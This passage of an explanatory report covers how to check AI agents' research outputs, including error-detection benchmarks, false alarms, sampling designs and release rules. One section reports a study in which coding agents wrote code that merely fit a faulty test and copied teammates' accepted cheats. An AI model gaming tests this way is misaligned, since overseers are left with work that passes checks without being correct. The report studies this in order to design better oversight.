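*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 91 real errors, rather than planted ones, from 83 papers whose authors had acknowledged them. In May 2025, the best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors. On a slightly different measure, one run found 18% and four runs together found 38%. Four runs would be expected to find 56% if every error had the same chance of being found in each run, independently of the other runs.

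A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro found over half of the equation and proof errors in that collection's mathematics and computer science papers. The paper used a different grading method and only part of the collection, so the difference between the two results is not an exact measure of improvement. The results still show that newer models can find many natural errors too.

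### Instructions and tools

How well a model reviews a paper can depend on its instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues first asked three models only to write a referee report. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the planted errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. They then tried a 471-word prompt that told the models to check citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency, with a short example of each. The share of planted errors each model found rose by 8 to 16 percentage points on the astrophysics papers and by 12 to 38 on the machine learning papers.

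With that prompt, a single call to GPT-5.5 found 69% of the astrophysics errors and 76% of the machine-learning ones. Skepthical, which runs several specialised agents, found 71% and 77%. Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper, while a single call with detailed instructions cost about 55 cents on average and took two minutes.

Detailed instructions also changed how Claude Code used its tools. When asked only for a referee report, it read the paper and replied, finding 29% of the astrophysics errors. With nearly 6,000 words of instructions, it wrote and ran 21 programs across the reviews and found 61%. But it never downloaded a cited paper, although it had access to them. Skepthical, which has to download cited papers, found 47% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. The team should build important checks into the process instead of leaving them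 to the reviewer.

Enforced retrieval made no clear difference on the machine-learning papers, where Skepthical found 53% of the citation errors and Claude Code found 60%. The models probably knew that literature well enough to recognise many wrong claims from memory. A team can't rely on the models' memory for obscure or very recent sources.

Alharbi found that instructions had a similar effect on weaker models. With an ordinary review prompt, the models found 12% of the planted errors. When told to compare the paper's claims with its results, tables and figures, they found 22%. The prompt should not state how many errors to expect, because the stated number can influence how many the model reports (*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, 2026). A paper's presentation can also mislead AI reviewers.

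### False alarms

The recall figures don't include the time people spend on wrong or trivial comments. The best system in Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, made 512 comments on ten papers and found 71 planted errors. It cost about four cents per planted error found, but at five minutes per comment, checking the comments on one paper would take a person more than four hours. The eleven systems together made 3,641 comments, including many duplicates. Litvak didn't assess whether the remaining comments were correct.

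*To Err Is Human* measured the precision of a checker made of two GPT-5 reviewers. The first lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or totals, and the second examines each one and removes false alarms. Both ignore matters of judgement, such as novelty or experimental design. The researchers confirmed that 263 of the checker's 316 flags in published papers were real mistakes, a precision of 83%. There were about five flags per paper, of which roughly one was a false alarm. At five minutes per flag, a person could check them in less than half an hour.

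Precision can look much lower when only reports that match known errors count as correct. Son and colleagues reported 6% for o3 because they treated every unmatched comment as false. Their case studies suggested that few of the unmatched comments were correct. In Song's experiment, about 70% of the reports matched no planted error, but some may have described real faults in the original work. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 83%.

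Zubeldia and colleagues used AI judges and calculation software to assess flags on papers without planted errors. For most systems, they judged fewer than 10% of the flags to be clearly false. The false rates for mathematics flags were much higher, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning for the leading systems. These rates may be unreliable because Skepthical's own mathematics module assessed the mathematics flags, and no person checked its verdicts.

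Better recall can also bring more false alarms. Models found more errors with the 471-word prompt than with the simple request, but the share of single models' flags on unaltered astrophysics papers that were false rose from between 1% and 9% to between 17% and 27%. With the much longer instructions, that share was 3% to 6%.

Even a correct comment can waste time. When Nguyen and colleagues opened their review tool to the public, users upvoted 407 comments and downvoted 283. An AI judge classified 39% of the downvoted comments as false alarms, 22% as correct points that the author had dismissed, 17% as trivial and 15% as unreasonable demands for detail. Only 2.5% of all comments received any vote, so these votes can't establish the tool's precision.

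Severity labels may help a person decide what to read first. In *To Err Is Human*, people considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, and the checker had labelled 62 of those substantive too, so a person who read only the checker's substantive flags would have seen 72% of them. The labels were less useful in Song's experiment, where reviewers from other companies marked as major or critical 70% of the reports that matched planted errors and 55% of the reports that did not.

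A model can filter another reviewer's comments, but it may also discard comments that point out real errors. For instance, when Claude Opus 5.5 checked reported numbers against result files, it accepted 19 of 53 unsupported ones. A team can measure how often this happens by having a person read a random sample of the discarded comments.

### Estimating the errors that remain

Two separate reviews can also provide an estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. The method is called capture–recapture because ecologists use it to count animals that they catch, mark and release.

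Suppose reviewer A finds 30 errors and reviewer B finds 24, of which 18 are the same. B has found 18 of A's 30 errors, or 60%. If B also finds 60% of all the errors, B's 24 finds imply a total of 24 / 0.6 = 40. The general formula is

estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both

Together, A and B have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so about 4 remain.

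The estimate is right only if B is as likely to find the errors A missed as the ones A found. In practice, some errors are easy for both reviewers to find and others are hard for both. B therefore finds a larger share of the errors A found than of the ones A missed, which makes the estimated total too low.

In Song's main comparison, the same-model reviewer found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. The formula gives a total of about 102, which would leave 17 undiscovered after the 85 that the pair found. The true total was 150, so 65 remained. Errors that no reviewer can see, such as the seven omissions in Litvak's test, don't affect the calculation.

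False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If A's list also contained 10 false alarms and B's contained 8 different ones, the formula would give 40 × 32 / 18, or about 71 errors instead of 40. Someone therefore has to confirm the reported errors before counting them.

When the estimate is based on confirmed errors, it is best treated as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to review the work further, but a low one doesn't justify stopping.

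### Keeping agents and reviewers apart

Reviews can also lose their independence when agents see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents were told not to write code that merely fitted the tests, and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

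When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the record, nearly all of them marked as rejected, and 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. The reviewer ran on the same model as these agents, so a model that often copied a cheat while working on a task could recognise one almost every time when its only job was to review. This is a good reason to keep the two roles separate.

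A fresh session also made cheating less likely to carry over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, and the behaviour varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The agents Vaid tested were writing code, so the results don't show directly that a reviewer would copy another reviewer's mistakes. But a reviewer that reads an earlier verdict can easily repeat it, and the two reviews would then count as agreement without providing a second check. They would also share more errors than independent reviews, which would make the capture–recapture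 estimate even lower.

A team can avoid much of this by giving each reviewer its own session with the output and its files, and by hiding the other reviews until all are complete. Removing rejected work from shared folders also seems sensible, although Vaid leaves its effect for future research. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Warnings work best before the system has accepted a cheat. When an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test, 20% of them cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

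## Deciding which outputs a person reviews

An output is more likely to be wrong if it fails an automated check, such as a rerun or a database search for its references, or if the reviewing agent raises a serious objection. A team that can't read every output can use these results to choose which ones to read. The best choice depends on whether the team wants to find errors or estimate how many there are.

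### Dividing checks between risk groups

In stratified sampling, a team sorts its outputs into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose a team has 1,000 outputs and time to read 100. It has marked 200 as high-risk, of which 20% (40) are bad, and the other 800 as low-risk, of which 1% (8) are bad. The overall error rate is 4.8%. The arithmetic assumes that readers recognise every bad output.

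To estimate the overall rate, the team should read more from groups that are large or that mix good and bad outputs. If nearly every output in a group is sound, a few checks are enough to establish its rate. The standard formula is Neyman allocation, which Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, apply to human checks of AI answers:

checks in a group = total checks × *NS* / (sum of *NS* over all groups)

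*N* is the number of outputs in the group and *S* is their standard deviation, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for a group with error rate *p*. *NS* is 200 × 0.40 = 80 for the high-risk group and 800 × 0.0995 ≈ 80 for the low-risk group, so the team should split its 100 checks about evenly between them.

To find errors, the team should use all 100 checks on the high-risk group, where each has a 20% chance of finding a bad output instead of 1%.

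| How the team uses 100 checks | Bad outputs found, on average | Standard error of the estimated overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 4.8 | 2.0 points |
| 20 high-risk, 80 low-risk | 4.8 | 1.9 points |
| 50 high-risk, 50 low-risk | 10.5 | 1.5 points |
| 100 high-risk | 20 | No estimate |

A plain random sample would need about 175 checks to be as precise as the even split. Reading only high-risk outputs finds the most errors but provides no information about the other 800. It also leaves 28 bad outputs in circulation, 20 of them in the high-risk group. Another 100 checks in that group would find those 20, but each error after that would take about 100 checks to find.

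An even split suits these numbers but can be a poor choice elsewhere. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when the audit took equal numbers from each group and 2.46 when it took numbers in proportion to group size. Most answers fell into a few groups, so the equal split used many checks on groups that hardly affected the overall estimate. Neyman allocation did only slightly better than proportional allocation, at 2.41 points, even though it used the true error rates, which a team would have to guess.

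A team could also have people label a few outputs to measure an AI judge's error rates, then use those rates to correct the judge's verdicts on the rest, but this rarely saves human work. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of models on text questions, and only 6 pairs needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit, even under ideal conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy this way would have taken four times as many labels as a random audit.

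### Weighting by the inverse of the sampling probability

When a team samples some groups more heavily than others, the share of bad outputs in the sample is a misleading estimate of the overall rate. With the even split, about 10.5% of the outputs the team reads are bad, more than twice the true rate. To correct for this, the team weights each output by the inverse of its probability of selection. A high-risk output had a 1 in 4 chance of selection, so it counts as 4 outputs, while a low-risk output had a 1 in 16 chance and counts as 16.

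If the reader finds 10 bad high-risk outputs and 1 bad low-risk one, the estimated number of bad outputs is 10 × 4 + 1 × 16 = 56, or 5.6% of the total. The same method works if each output has its own probability of selection, as long as the team records those probabilities when it draws the sample.

The risk scores don't have to be accurate. As Choi and colleagues point out, the estimate is valid because the team selects outputs at random within each group and weights the results by group size. Inaccurate scores only make the estimate less precise. Large weights also reduce its precision, since one more bad output in the low-risk sample would raise the estimate by 1.6 percentage points.

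### Random checks on outputs that look safe

Weighting can't correct for outputs that had no chance of being selected. If people read only what the checks flag, they will never learn about errors the checks miss. The best AI reviewers miss about three in ten planted errors.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how reviewing only the outputs a model flags can mislead. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. Its "remote" labels were highly precise, so an audit of those labels alone would have found little wrong. But the model had missed 55% of the remote jobs, and these paid about 8% more than similar ones it had caught. As a result, the estimated pay premium for remote work was nearly 40% too low. Farahat corrected the estimate by auditing random samples of both flagged and unflagged postings. In the largest unflagged group, one audited posting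 could represent 300, so a single misjudgement could have a large effect on the corrected estimate.

Farahat also recommends hiding the outcome from readers. Seeing a job's salary seemed to change a person's judgment of whether the job was remote, although the evidence was not conclusive. For the same reason, a team might hide an output's risk group from the reviewer, who could otherwise read outputs in a "safe" group less carefully.

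High scores can also hide errors. Liu and colleagues used automatic scores to divide 250 human checks among groups of answers from each of 19 question-answering systems. For one system, the scores implied that nearly all the answers in the top-scoring group were supported by their sources, so the allocation rule cut that group's checks from 25 to 5. People judged only 77% of those answers to be supported, and the cut raised the mean squared error of the overall estimate by 72%. The rule helped with 13 of the systems, though, and halved the error in the best case. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with checks in proportion to group size, so that a large group isn't neglected because its scores are high.

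Lawyers call a random check of this kind an elusion test. They sample the documents that a search has set aside as irrelevant to a lawsuit. The law firm Hunton describes a case in which the court found such a test reasonable and proportional. In another case, *O2COOL v. Deal Genius*, a sample of 2,397 from 590,706 documents contained two that one side should have handed over, according to the court record on FindLaw. At that rate, the full set would contain about 490.

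A small sample of safe-looking outputs leaves a lot of uncertainty about how many are bad. If the team checks 50 of the 800 low-risk outputs in the example and finds them all sound, the group could still contain about 45 bad ones, more than in the high-risk group. The team can reduce this uncertainty by adding random checks every week, as long as the agent and the work stay the same.

### Stakes and stated confidence

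The consequences of an error matter as much as its likelihood. Suppose an internal memo has a 20% chance of an error that would waste 30 minutes, and a grant application has a 2% chance of one that would waste 600 minutes. The expected losses are 6 and 12 minutes, so if both take equally long to read, the reviewer should read the application first.

Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, use costs to decide when a result needs no further checking. Let *W* be the cost of leaving a usable result unreleased and *I* the extra cost of releasing an invalid one. If the result has a probability *p* of being invalid, releasing it costs *p*(*I* + *W*) on average, while withholding it costs *W*. Release is therefore cheaper when

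*p* < *W* / (*I* + *W*)

If releasing an invalid result is 19 times as bad as withholding a usable one, the team should release only results with less than a 5% chance of being invalid.

Acharya and colleagues tested validation guided by risk estimates on two scientific workflows with deliberately introduced faults. Fixed rules without extra validation released 37 invalid results, and validating every result released none. Risk-guided validation also released none and used 31% fewer validations, but it released somewhat fewer correct results. They could not show that using the risk estimates to choose what to validate worked better than choosing at random. The estimates ranked an invalid result as riskier than a valid one only 62% to 65% of the time. A team can test its own risk scores by comparing how many errors people find in high-risk outputs with how many they find in a random sample.

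Reviewers can also read less when an agent states its confidence. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four models on six kinds of financial document work. Reviewers would start with the items the model was least confident about and stop at a threshold meant to leave errors in no more than 1% of items. Without stated confidence, they had no basis for skipping any items. When the models had to cite passages and state their confidence, reviewers needed to read 49% of the items, and the error limit held in 17 of 20 combinations of model and task.

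Ahuja set the threshold on half of the cases and measured the result on the other half. Setting it with knowledge of the errors would have given 40% instead of 49%, but no team could do that in practice. The saving may be smaller for research reports, because when the models summarised fund filings, their confidence was hardly better than chance at distinguishing correct statements from wrong ones.

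### Checking the claims behind a conclusion

The same reasoning applies within a single output. A reader can check every claim the conclusion depends on and a random sample of the rest. The conclusion depends on a claim if finding the claim false would change the conclusion or remove its support. For example, if a paper concludes that a new method beats an older one, that conclusion depends on both scores, on the use of the same test data and on a fair attempt to tune the older method.

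Suppose 12 of a paper's 147 numerical claims support its conclusion. The reader checks all 12 and a random 20 of the other 135, which takes about an hour at two minutes each, compared with nearly five hours for all 147. If one of the 12 is wrong, a careful reader will find it, whereas a random sample of 32 claims from the whole paper would include it only 22% of the time. If the 20 randomly chosen claims are all correct, as many as 17 of the 135 could still be wrong, but none of those errors would overturn the conclusion.

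Finding the essential claims is easier if the agent records how it reached them. *VeriGraph* (2026) describes a system that builds a graph while the agent analyses data, linking raw data to computed results, results to simple claims, and those claims to the ones derived from them. A reviewer can start at the conclusion and follow the links back to the data. Steps that support several results are worth checking first, because an error there can spoil all of them, as Acharya and colleagues note.

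The graph won't contain experiments that the agent left out, so the reviewer still needs the full log of runs. Letting the agent decide which claims matter is also risky, since it may overlook the assumption that is wrong.

### How to test a release rule

A release rule does more than set priorities, because it lets people use some outputs that nobody has read. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents a way to test such rules before relying on them. A generator model answers a task, and a verifier model scores the answer from 0 to 1 and comments on it. If the score is below a threshold, the generator tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. The rule releases the first answer that reaches the threshold. If no answer does, a human expert takes over the task.

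The team starts by listing the candidate rules. Cho and Sun combined three thresholds (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) with limits of one to ten rounds, which made 30 rules. The team also sets the error rate it will tolerate among released answers and the risk it will accept of approving a rule that exceeds that rate. Cho and Sun set these at 5% and 10%.

Next, the team randomly assigns one of the thresholds to each pilot task and runs the agents until an answer passes. An expert then marks that answer right or wrong. If an answer passes in round four, the expert's label counts for every rule with that threshold and a limit of at least four rounds, because all of them would release the same answer. It doesn't count for other thresholds, where a different answer might pass first. The team fixes the number of labels in advance so that it can't end the pilot when the results happen to look good.

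For each rule, the team then calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were 5%. As with a spot-check, to be 95% confident that a single rule's error rate is below 5%, the team needs 59 labels if the experts find no errors, or 93 if they find one.

Testing many rules makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. Cho and Sun correct for this with the weighted Holm method, which divides the total risk among the rules before the pilot. The team first tests the rule with the strongest evidence relative to its share. If that rule passes, the team divides its share among the remaining rules and continues testing until one fails. In the study, each ten-round rule started with a ninth of the 10% risk, so 88 labels without an error would be enough to approve it.

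Finally, the team adopts the approved rule that released the largest share of the pilot tasks. If no rule passes, experts handle every task. The method gives at least a 90% chance that the chosen rule's error rate is within the tolerance, however unreliable the verifier's scores are.

It depends on how accurate the experts' labels are. If experts recognise only half of the bad answers, a single rule needs 119 clean labels instead of 59.

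### A case study with financial questions

Cho and Sun tried the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports. The generator was GPT-5.4 mini and the verifier was a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna. The labels came from an automatic grader, a review by OpenAI's Codex and a researcher's decisions on unclear cases, rather than from working experts. Repeated attempts raised the generator's accuracy from 54% in the first round to 89% in the tenth, but releasing every final answer would still have exceeded the 5% tolerance.

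They repeated the pilot 30 times for each number of labels and tested the chosen rules on 1,000 separate questions. They also tested simpler rules that used no expert labels and released an answer after several high scores in a row.

| Release rule | Share of tasks released | Error rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tested with 1,000 labels | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Tested with 3,000 labels | 17.5% | 1.2% |
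| Tested with 5,000 labels | 24.17% | 1.2% |
| Scores of at least 0.90, three times in a row | 86.9% | 8.2% |
| Scores of at least 0.95, five times in a row | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Scores of 1.00, three times in a row | 1.3% | 0% |

Releasing outputs based on high scores alone either let through too many errors or released almost nothing. Even requiring five scores in a row of at least 0.95 left the error rate above the tolerance. The verifier didn't see its earlier scores, but the same model may well repeat a mistake when it reads a similar answer.

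The averages for the tested rules obscure an all-or-nothing result. With 1,000 labels, the method approved a rule in only 3 of the 30 pilots, but with 5,000 it chose that same rule in 29. The rule required one perfect score within ten rounds and released 25% of the test questions. More labels didn't improve the rule, but they made the team much more likely to have enough evidence to use it.

This took thousands of labels partly because most of them were for the other thresholds. Many more answers reached 0.90 or 0.95 than 1.00, so only about 120 of the first 1,000 labels would have been for 1.00, the strictest threshold. With so few, a single error would prevent approval. A team that tested only that threshold would need far fewer labels, but it would have to guess correctly in advance which threshold was worth testing.

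The steady error rate of 1.2% is also weaker evidence than it seems. The pilots nearly always led to the same rule, and Cho and Sun tested it on the same questions each time, so the figure comes from about 3 errors in 250 released answers. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%, which is still within the tolerance.

On a harder subset of the questions, the method approved no rule at the 5% tolerance, even with 800 labels. The strictest ten-round rule had an error rate of 1.5% in the data used for the pilots, but too few of the labels applied to it for the method to approve it. When Cho and Sun raised the tolerance to 10%, the method approved that rule in 22 of 30 pilots.

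The number of labels needed grows quickly as a rule's true error rate approaches the tolerance. In simulations with a tolerance of 10%, the method needed 600 labels for a good chance of approving a rule with a 5% error rate, and 16,300 for a rule with a 9% error rate. Large pilots make most sense for teams with many similar tasks. If 5,000 labels lead to a rule that releases a quarter of the tasks, the team must process another 20,000 tasks before the rule has released as many answers as the experts labelled. A team that already reviews everything can collect the labels as part of its normal work.

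### When to test a rule again

Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only if the generator, the verifier and their instructions stay the same after the pilot. A team should therefore retest its rule if it changes either model, rewrites a prompt, gives the agent new tools or starts a new kind of task.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) sets confidence thresholds for small models answering multiple-choice questions, meant to keep the error rate within a specified limit. Even a change of prompt can break that guarantee, but recalibrating the thresholds can restore it.

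A change in the mix of tasks can have the same effect without any change to the agent. Suppose a rule's error rate is 2% on routine analyses and 14% on difficult ones. The overall rate is 5% if a quarter of the released outputs are difficult, and 8% if half are. In Salem and colleagues' tests, a single threshold for all questions exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix changed. Separate rules for routine and difficult work would avoid this, but each would need its own labels.

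Thresholds can fail on new kinds of task. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for a 10% error rate and then gave the models unfamiliar tasks. The error rate exceeded 10% in 5 to 15 of 27 tests when the threshold used the model's highest probability, and in 3 to 5 when it used several signals. No method can guarantee an error rate for changes that nobody has seen, but some changes can be detected. Confidence-based monitors missed changes in the mix of correct answers, and a simple comparison of how often the model chose each answer before and after detected 95% to 99% of those missed changes. A team could similarly track what kinds of task its agents receive and what share of outputs its rule releases without review.

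*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of earlier requests and a fresh set of unfamiliar ones. The team runs the old and new versions on the fixed set and counts how often the decision to release an output or send it to a person changes. If it changes for 12 of 300 requests, someone should look at those 12. A low count doesn't prove that the update is safe, because both versions might release an answer when the new one is wrong, so people also need to label a random sample of the new version's released answers. The team can send all the new version's outputs back to reviewers until the release rule passes again.

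## Comparing the methods on hours spent and errors missed

A team comparing ways of checking has to weigh reviewers' hours against the errors that still get through. Lijo's model, which gave the error rate at which checking stops being worthwhile, measures both in minutes. It also gives the best length of time to spend checking each output, which leads to a surprising prediction about better agents.

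### How long to check an output

In Lijo's example, an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find and 10 minutes to repair, but takes up 600 minutes if it is missed. Checking therefore saves time only when the error rate is above 0.85%.

Above that threshold, the reviewer has to decide when to stop. Lijo assumes that each minute of checking has the same chance of turning up an error that is still there. The chance of finding it within *V* minutes is then

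1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

If κ is 5 minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15. Each extra minute finds less, so the reviewer should stop once another minute would save less than a minute of later trouble. That happens when the share of outputs with an undetected error has fallen to the threshold. For an error rate *q* before checking, the best checking time is

*V* = κ ln(*q* / threshold)

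| Error rate before checking | Best checking time | Errors found | Error rate after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | None | 0.5% |

If a new agent lowers the error rate from 10% to 1%, the reviewer has less to find, so they check less and save 11.5 minutes per output, but as many errors escape as before. Fewer errors escape only when the agent's error rate drops below the threshold, when errors become more harmful or easier to repair, or when checking gets faster. If links from each claim to its source halved the time needed to find an error, the threshold would fall to 0.42%, and so would the share of errors that escape.

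The constant escape rate depends on how people are assumed to search. When Lijo tried other search patterns, the escape rate changed with the agent's error rate. It also changes if the reviewer stops at the first error instead of checking for a fixed time. In that case, 0.60% of outputs go out with an error when the agent's error rate is 30% and 0.84% when it is 2%, so slightly more outputs with errors get through when the agent is better.

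The model also assumes that an output has at most one serious error, that repairs always work and that checks raise no false alarms. A paper with 147 numerical claims could easily contain several serious errors. The reviewer must also know the current agent's error rate, which few teams have measured.

### What over-trust costs

A reviewer who thinks the agent is more reliable than it is will stop too early. If the true error rate is *m* times the rate the reviewer believes, the expected loss per output is

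κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

Suppose the true error rate is 30% and the reviewer believes it is 3%. The reviewer checks each output for 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8, and 8.5% of outputs go out with an error instead of 0.85%. The extra errors lose more time than the shorter check saves, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes per output. The opposite mistake, believing that errors are ten times as common as they are, loses only 7 minutes. A team that is unsure of its agent's error rate should therefore assume a high one.

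The formula holds only under the same assumptions as before, and only if both reviewers do at least some checking. But the prediction that over-trust makes work faster and worse holds for any search pattern. Over-trust can also affect whether people use an agent at all. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), overly optimistic workers delegate too many tasks, and quality falls.

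### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested these predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short financial briefs that each gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. The figures came from quarterly reports that the companies filed after the models' training data was collected. Each brief contained either no error or one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter.

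The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time and needed nine lookups to check them all. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer mostly followed this arithmetic. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in three quarters of its reviews, and at 10% or more it always checked every line. It almost never checked only a few lines, although in a separate test one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors and three caught 48%. The model predicts a gradual increase in checking, so it describes the reviewer's average amount of checking but not its individual decisions. The test also couldn't confirm that the escape rate stays constant, because a reviewer that makes all nine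 lookups catches everything.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 12 of them wrong, and told it the drafter's error rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups for 29 of the drafts, and a wrong figure got through in 9 of the 40 briefs (22.5%). When Lijo stated the true rate of 30% for the same drafts, no wrong figures got through. By the instructions' figures for checking time and harm, understating the rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of harm.

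The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that showed the error, so it missed errors because it didn't look up those lines. A warning to treat the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. Wrong figures still remained in 7 of 40 briefs, and in 26 of the reviews the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but checked nothing.

In another part of the study, Lijo did not mention the drafter's record, and the reviewer checked every line of all 20 drafts. Omitting the expected error rate from the prompt may therefore be safer than adding a warning, and requiring all nine lookups would be safer still.

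This was a small test of one model whose instructions spelled out the costs. With 12 wrong drafts in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the 22.5% runs from 10% to 35%. The errors were planted because the drafter used in the rest of the study made no mistakes in 140 briefs. The results don't show how people would respond to the same false figure, although the consultants in Dell'Acqua's experiment were also faster and more often wrong.

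### Review time compared with production time

Ahuja argues that an agent's value depends more on how much of its work people still have to check than on how often it is right.

If people review a share *s* of the items, and reviewing an item takes a fraction *f* of the time needed to produce it, they save 1 − *sf* of the working time, ignoring repairs. In Ahuja's tests, *s* was 49% when the models cited passages and stated their confidence.

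| Review time as a share of production time | Time saved if people review everything | Time saved if people review 49% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 95% |
| 27% (GDPval) | 73% | 87% |
| 80% | 20% | 61% |

Skipping items saves the most time where checking is slow, but slow checks often require judgement, and in such work stated confidence can be a poor guide to which items to skip. Ahuja calculated the 49% from the models' answers and did not time any reviewers, so the actual saving could differ.

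Ahuja also had the models check their own answers against the source. This lowered the share of answers that people had to review from 49% to 44% and raised the average running time from 12 to 22 seconds. The extra ten seconds of computing is minor compared with the reduction in human review, but the 1% error limit held in only 16 of 20 combinations of model and task, compared with 17 without the check. The check also did not detectably improve accuracy.

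Among scientists who said AI saved them time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output, according to a survey cited in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026).

### A worked comparison

In this hypothetical example, a team has 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain a material error. A reader takes 30 minutes to read each output in full and catches 80% of the faulty outputs.

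Automated checks flag 40% of the bad outputs and 10% of the sound ones. A second agent then reads only the outputs that passed, and flags 60% of the bad ones and 10% of the sound ones. A person spends 10 minutes on each flag and always recognises a real error. A person also reads a random 60 of the outputs that no person has read yet. The hours exclude repairs.

| Method | Human hours | Errors found | Errors missed |
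|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 500 | 40 | 10 |
| 5% spot-check | 25 | 2 | 48 |
| Automated checks | 19 | 20 | 30 |
| Automated checks and second agent | 36 | 38 | 12 |
| Automated checks, second agent and random sample | 66 | 39 | 11 |

The automated checks raise 115 flags, 20 of them correct, and clearing them all takes about 19 hours. The second agent adds about 104 flags, 18 of them correct, and clearing those takes another 17 hours. The team finds about one error an hour by clearing flags and one every 12.5 hours by reading outputs in full, whether it reads all of them or only 5%.

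With all three steps, the team spends 13% of the time that full review takes and misses about one more error. The sample takes 30 of the 66 hours and on average finds fewer than one error, so it mainly serves to estimate what the other checks missed. Even if the reader finds no errors in the sample, there could still be nearly 50 bad outputs among the roughly 780 that no one had looked at before sampling.

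### Less favourable assumptions

The combined method looks much worse under some plausible changes. Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the rest.

| Change to the combined method | Human hours | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 11 |
| Second agent finds 30% of the remaining errors | 65 | 20 |
| People recognise only 80% of the real errors flagged | 66 | 19 |
| Second agent raises a false alarm on every output it reads | 200 | 11 |
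| 300 of the outputs are bad | 90 | 67 |

A second agent may well find only 30% of the errors the automated checks left, because the easy ones are already gone and the two agents may share blind spots. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. In the study, 106 agents built on nine models attempted the same 20 data-analysis tasks. When two agents with the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. Since 30% of all answers were wrong or missing, an agent that repeated a task another agent with the same model had failed would have succeeded only about a third of the time. Reviewing an answer is not the same as repeating the work, but a model that fails a task once will often fail it again.

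With the weaker second agent, the team misses almost twice as many errors but spends about the same number of hours, so it couldn't detect the problem from its time sheets. It couldn't reliably tell from the sample of 60 either, because it would find no errors there 48% of the time with the better agent and 28% of the time with the weaker one. The team would need to pool samples from many batches, or plant errors, to know how well its second agent works.

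The example also favours the combined method by assuming that people always confirm a real error when it is flagged, while people who read every output in full miss 20% of the bad ones. A flag should help by showing people where to look, but they can still dismiss a correct flag. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes audits of 340 statistical claims by an agent and by people. The two audits agreed on 86% of the claims, and a third check to resolve the disagreements found mistakes in both.

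A false-alarm rate of 10% per output is low for an AI reviewer that comments on a whole paper. The checker in *To Err Is Human* raised about one false alarm per paper. At that rate, the combined method would take 200 hours, mostly to clear the second agent's false alarms. Full review would still take much longer, at 500 hours.

An error rate of 5% may also be too low. Jiang and Colditz's 30% comes from a test environment and includes missing answers, which are easy to spot. At that rate, with 300 bad outputs, full review would miss 60 and the combined method 67. The sample would be very useful in this case because it would almost certainly contain errors that the reader recognised, and the team could return the whole batch to the agent instead of using the rest.

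### When escaped errors cost more

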